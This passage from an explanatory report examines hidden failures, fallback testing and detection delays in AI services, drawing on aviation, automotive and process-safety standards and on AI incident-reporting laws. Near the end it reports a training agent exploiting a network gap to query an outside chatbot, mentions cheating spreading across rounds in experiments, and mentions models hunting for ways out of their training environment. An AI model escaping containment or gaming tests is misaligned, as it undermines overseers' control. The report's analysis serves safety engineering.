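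| Window | Independent failures | 10% of failures shared | Correlation factor of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 0.17 a year | 0.24 a year | 0.24 a year |
| 7 days | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 day | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 1 hour | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

A company that knew only the 31-day figure could not tell which of the last two columns applied to it. If it then adopted one-day recovery, it would have a double failure either every 10 years or every 130 years.

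The evidence on programs and language models mostly supports the 10% model's structure, which includes a shared part that speed can't remove. When two programs contain the same mistake, an input that makes one fail because of it also makes the other fail immediately. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) similarly finds that shared difficulty sets a minimum error rate for groups of language models, which adding models can't reduce. The PocketOS deletion, in which one command removed the database and its backups, also fits this pattern.

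The correlation factor fits better when one failure leads to another after a delay. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread from one round to the next, which left time for a warning to work. At GitLab, the accidental deletion happened about half an hour into the repair of an earlier failure. Quicker detection or a safer repair procedure can prevent some of these later failures.

Loss of human skill fits neither model well. The decline would happen while the AI system is working, so detecting the system's faults sooner wouldn't prevent it, though testing or practising without AI might.

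The 10% is invented, and the studies of language models don't measure the real figure. Kim and colleagues' 60%, for example, applies to wrong answers to single questions, whereas the calculation requires the share of serious failures that affect both components. Their results do make a shared fraction of zero hard to believe when both components are language models.

Faster detection still helps when failures are shared, because both components would be out of action for one day instead of 31 and fewer customers would receive wrong answers. Once the window is short, though, reducing double failures further requires a more independent fallback. Cutting the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would lower the total from 0.10 to about 0.015 double failures a year with a one-day window, but only from 0.24 to 0.18 with a 31-day window.

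### Where separate failure is a reasonable assumption

Some components do fail separately. Judging by ByteDance's records, defects in the processors used to train models seem largely independent from one machine to another. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, many programs failed on the same cases, but 50 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems shared no more failures than chance would predict. A company could look for such a pair by testing its programs on the same inputs.

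According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the theory developed by Littlewood and Miller shows that two systems can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided designers choose methods with different weaknesses. For the bank, a simple limit on how many small payments a card can make in an hour would catch some of the new fraud that the model misses. That might make the limit a better fallback than last year's model, even if it is a poor fraud detector overall.

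A fallback doesn't always have to solve the same problem as the main system. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system in Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement between the two programs controlling the slats and flaps disconnected the system, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. Both systems needed only to detect a disagreement and have a safe way to stop, so the second program didn't have to be right when the first was wrong. If both programs had given the same wrong answer, however, the error would have gone unnoticed.

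Many AI services could use a similar arrangement, such as holding a payment or sending a case to a person when two checks disagree. It works less well where stopping is harmful, as in emergency care, or where disagreements are too frequent for reviewers to keep up with. A company can estimate how much protection a second system gives by running it on cases the first got wrong. If the second system also fails on half of them, it can correct at most half of the first system's errors, even if it rarely fails overall.

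## Rules and practice: which engineering fields limit hidden time, and what AI rules count

Most companies that run AI systems can choose whether to test a fallback this way, but aircraft manufacturers can't. Before selling a new airliner in the United States or Europe, they must show how long certain failures could stay hidden and what would happen if another followed. Standards for cars and chemical plants also limit hidden faults but measure them differently.

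### Aircraft: a hidden failure followed by one more

Until recently, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could approve an airliner on which a hidden failure and one more could together cause a disaster. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since 26 September 2024, changed this for new designs. It defines a "significant latent failure" as a hidden failure that would be hazardous or catastrophic when combined with one or more specific failures or events. The manufacturer must eliminate such failures where practical and otherwise minimise the time they stay hidden, unless the system would be safe enough even with the failure present.

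Stricter conditions apply when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer then has to show that:

- it is impractical to add more fault tolerance;
- once one hidden failure has occurred, the chance that another completes the catastrophe is "remote", meaning that it might happen several times across a fleet but probably not to any given aircraft;
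- the hidden failures that could combine with a given second failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

The combination must also be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, puts at one in a billion per flight hour. If the hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the second failure may occur no more than about once in a million flight hours. If the second failure is ten times as frequent, the chance that the hidden one is present must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

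One way to meet the guidance on minimising hidden time is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the exposure time at or below 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 flight hours would need checking every 100 flight hours. By the same standard, a company whose fallback breaks once a year would have to test it about every nine hours.

The FAA prefers monitors that report a failure immediately. If that isn't practical, it wants automatic or pilot-initiated checks, such as one before the first flight of the day, rather than maintenance at long intervals. It also treats the loss of a warning as a failure in itself. Under a rule like this, Wu's 67 checks that ran no code would have counted as failures even if everything they were meant to check worked.

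A monitor can be useful even if it misses single faults. MathPages' *Latent Catastrophe* considers an aircraft with two parts that can fail unnoticed and that mechanics repair every 1,400 flight hours. If a warning is added that comes on only when both have failed, and mechanics must then repair them before the next flight, the average chance that both are broken falls by a factor of about 63. Either fault alone can still stay hidden for 1,400 hours. The equivalent for an AI service might be an alarm that goes off only when the model and its fallback fail the same test cases.

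The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The FAA counts several failures as one if they "cannot be shown to be independent", so the manufacturer must prove independence. By that definition, a joint failure of two language models that share many of their errors would probably count as a single failure.

The FAA expected the rule to cost manufacturers almost nothing, because they already had to meet similar criteria in *CS-25 Amendment 24*, which the European regulator EASA published in January 2020. This estimate doesn't show what such limits would cost an industry that had never had them.

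### Cars: the share of faults that nobody would notice

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, sets a target for how many faults someone or something would notice. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* gives the definition of its latent-fault metric, in which each quantity is a failure rate:

latent-fault metric = (detected or perceived multiple-point faults + safe faults) / (all multiple-point faults + safe faults)

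A multiple-point fault is dangerous only when combined with another fault. The car's diagnostics may detect it, or the driver may notice it, for example because the steering feels heavier.

The target depends on how dangerous a failure would be, and at the strictest level it is 90%. At that level, if the faults in the formula occur at a total rate of 200 per billion hours, no more than 20 per billion hours can be faults that neither the car nor the driver would notice. The metric doesn't limit how long such a fault could last, so the fault might remain for the life of the car.

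Counting the driver makes sense, since users also noticed many of the failures in AI services. But the metric would not cover most of those failures. Texas Instruments (2020) distinguishes systematic faults from random hardware faults, which occur because all electronics eventually fail. Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU* explains that engineers apply the analysis behind the metric only to hardware, to assess random faults. The metric therefore excludes data drift and software bugs.

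### Chemical plants: how often to test a valve

An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may sit open for years, so nobody knows whether it would still close. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, deals with this through proof tests, in which engineers deliberately operate the equipment to find hidden faults. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives the basic formula in HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*:

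average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

The interval is halved for the same reason as with disk audits. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the result is also the average share of the test interval during which the equipment can't do its job.

Suppose a valve develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average.

| Proof tests | Chance that the valve fails when needed |
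|---|---|
| Every year, finding every fault | 5% |
| Every month, finding every fault | 0.4% |
| Every month, finding 90% of faults, with the rest found at an overhaul every ten years | 5.4% |

In the last row, almost all the risk comes from the one fault in ten that the monthly test misses, because that fault stays hidden for five years on average. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) describes the assumption that proof tests reveal every hidden fault as "overly optimistic" for many applications. A realistic test may require engineers to upset the process deliberately, which can be impossible or dangerous.

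A second valve helps less than one might expect because some failures affect both valves. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives these shared failures a separate term in its formula for two devices when either one is enough. If 10% of failures are shared and engineers test both valves every year, separate failures contribute about 0.3% to the chance that neither valve works, and shared failures contribute 0.5%. With monthly tests, these contributions fall to 0.002% and 0.04%, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared failures. As in the earlier calculation, testing shortens the time that both valves are out of action but doesn't prevent shared failures.

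HSE restricts its formula to equipment needed no more than once a year and assumes that repairs are short compared with the test interval. The formula suits a bank's emergency rules better than a second AI provider that handles traffic every week. Regular use already tests the second provider, though customers suffer if it fails.

### AI laws start counting at discovery

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. The Act calls this post-market monitoring, but it sets no maximum time between checks and no numerical limit like the FAA's 1 in 1,000. It classes models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the bank's model would fall outside these duties.

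The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

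Two US state laws cover the developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Time to report | When the time starts | Must the company test its fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or less for some incidents | The provider becomes aware of the incident | No |
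| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | No |

None of these periods includes detection latency. If a faulty system harms people for 60 days before its provider notices, the provider can report the incident on day 75 and still meet a 15-day deadline.

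If the law doesn't limit how long an incident can go undiscovered, a company that monitors its systems poorly has fewer incidents to report. Punishing the company for failing to report incidents it didn't know about would be unreasonable. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by limiting how long a failure can stay hidden, which a manufacturer can plan for before anything goes wrong.

The state laws would also exclude most of the failures described earlier, because their reporting duties concern catastrophic risks rather than wrong answers. Companies' safety documents have a similar focus. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both California's law and the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, covers "catastrophic" and "systemic" risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that legislation increasingly uses such frameworks to hold companies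 accountable. Failures that a framework omits may therefore go without legal oversight too.

The AI Act mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a high-risk system robust. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer systems in general, requires banks and other financial firms to test their backup and restoration procedures periodically. It could require the bank to check that it can restore an archived fraud model, though the restored model might still miss this year's fraud.

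AI regulators would struggle to copy the FAA's probabilities, since nobody has reliable failure rates for most models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. It says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Regulators could still require monthly restore tests without knowing a model's failure rate.

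### A stop within 35 seconds

AI developers have made more measurable progress on stopping a system quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes its safeguards from training to release, including the 35-second stop for research jobs mentioned earlier. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

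The time before a halt order can be much longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. A 35-second stop would have been less than half a per cent of those two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after detection, unlike in Wu's assistant, so a quicker decision would have helped more than a better monitor.

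OpenAI designed the stop system so that model output also stops if the system itself goes down. This addresses latent faults because staff would notice a breakdown immediately, instead of discovering it when they needed to halt a dangerous job. The drawback is that such a breakdown could interrupt research that was running properly.

### Which measures are worth the cost

Rehearsed restores have the strongest support and require fairly few resources. Engineers load a backup or an earlier model onto a separate machine and check that it works. A single rehearsal would have shown GitLab that its backup storage was empty. The rehearsal should use a realistic amount of traffic, because the fallback that Pandey and Singh studied worked with five conversations but not with 100. It should also include recent cases with known answers, to test whether the old model is still accurate as well as whether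 it runs.

Planted faults test an alarm much as a restore tests a backup, and Wu's experience suggests that a few deliberate breakages can reveal a great deal. For a model, engineers can add known wrong answers to the material a monitor checks, without showing them to customers. If the monitor flags all 20 in a random sample of these answers, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 14% of faults of that kind. The test doesn't cover kinds of fault nobody thought to plant. OpenAI addresses part of that problem by having teams of its strongest models constantly look for ways out of its training environment, 日本時事新聞 reports.

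Keeping old copies for longer takes more storage, but a company can go back further without keeping many more of them. Suppose it has room for 27 copies of a model or database. The last 27 daily copies would go back less than a month, while seven daily, eight weekly and 12 monthly copies would go back about a year, although restoring one of the oldest might mean losing up to a month of good work. Longer retention is most useful when engineers can tell which copies are clean, which is why certified checkpoints matter in training. Privacy law may limit how long a company can keep personal data.

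In a staged release, a new version first serves a small share of users. OpenAI argues that tests before release never perfectly match real use, so developers should combine them with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. The old version keeps serving everyone else, so the company also knows that its fallback works.

Staged release can slow detection if the company doesn't adjust its monitoring. In the earlier example, detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% took about 1,300 labelled cases, or 13 days at 100 a day. If the new version serves 5% of users and the company labels 100 random cases a day from all its traffic, only about five of them come from the new version, and detection takes around 260 days. If all 100 come from the new version, detection takes 13 days again. Staged release also doesn't help with drift, because there is no new version to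 hold back.

Fast rollback works best for obvious faults and would make little difference to a fault that takes weeks to notice. In July 2025, OpenAI deployed a faulty change that caused errors in ChatGPT's search for about 35 minutes before a rollback restored normal service, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*.

Continuous evaluation in production is probably the most expensive of these measures, but it is also the only one that can detect ordinary drift. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives one indication of the cost, though OpenAI's monitors check for dangerous behaviour rather than lower accuracy. For the bank, the main expense would be finding out which payments were fraudulent. Doubling its labels from 100 to 200 a day would cut the 13 days to about six or seven, but the 30-day wait for disputes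 would remain, so the total would fall only from 43 days to about 36. The bank might do better to spend the money on investigating a small random sample of payments as soon as they occur.

### Too many alarms

More monitoring also produces more false alarms, and responding to them can cause harm. If a company has 50 monitors and each gives a false alarm once every 100 days, it will get about 180 false alarms a year. If each one triggers an automatic rollback and 1% of rollbacks go wrong, for instance by restoring the wrong version, false alarms alone would cause nearly two incidents a year. Staff who deal with a false alarm every other day may also stop taking alarms seriously, which could increase detection latency.

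Monitoring tools can cause outages too. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services were badly disrupted or unavailable at some point during a period of more than four hours. New software the company was introducing to collect data on how its systems were running caused the disruption.

Aviation regulators take this objection seriously but have not abandoned monitoring. The FAA tells manufacturers to assess unwanted alerts as part of the safety analysis, and it lets them suppress some warnings during take-off, when distracting the crew could be more dangerous than leaving them uninformed. It also accepts a longer hidden time if frequent checks would require complicated maintenance beside the runway, where mistakes are more likely.

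An AI company can similarly separate the alarm from the rollback. After an alarm, someone might grade a few hundred recent answers, and the company would roll back only if those confirmed a problem. Grading adds some delay. A stricter alarm threshold also reduces false alarms and adds relatively little delay. In the earlier example of a rise from 5% to 7%, making false alarms ten times rarer took only about six more days at 100 labels a day. If all 50 monitors were like that one, the company would have about 18 false alarms a year instead of 180. Six days may be too long for a system that could injure someone, so the company may have to accept more false alarms there and choose a response that does less harm than a rollback, such as sending doubtful cases to a person.

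The objection is much weaker for tests of the fallback. Engineers can usually repeat a failed restore within hours to check whether the problem is real, and they can do so on a separate machine while the live service keeps running.
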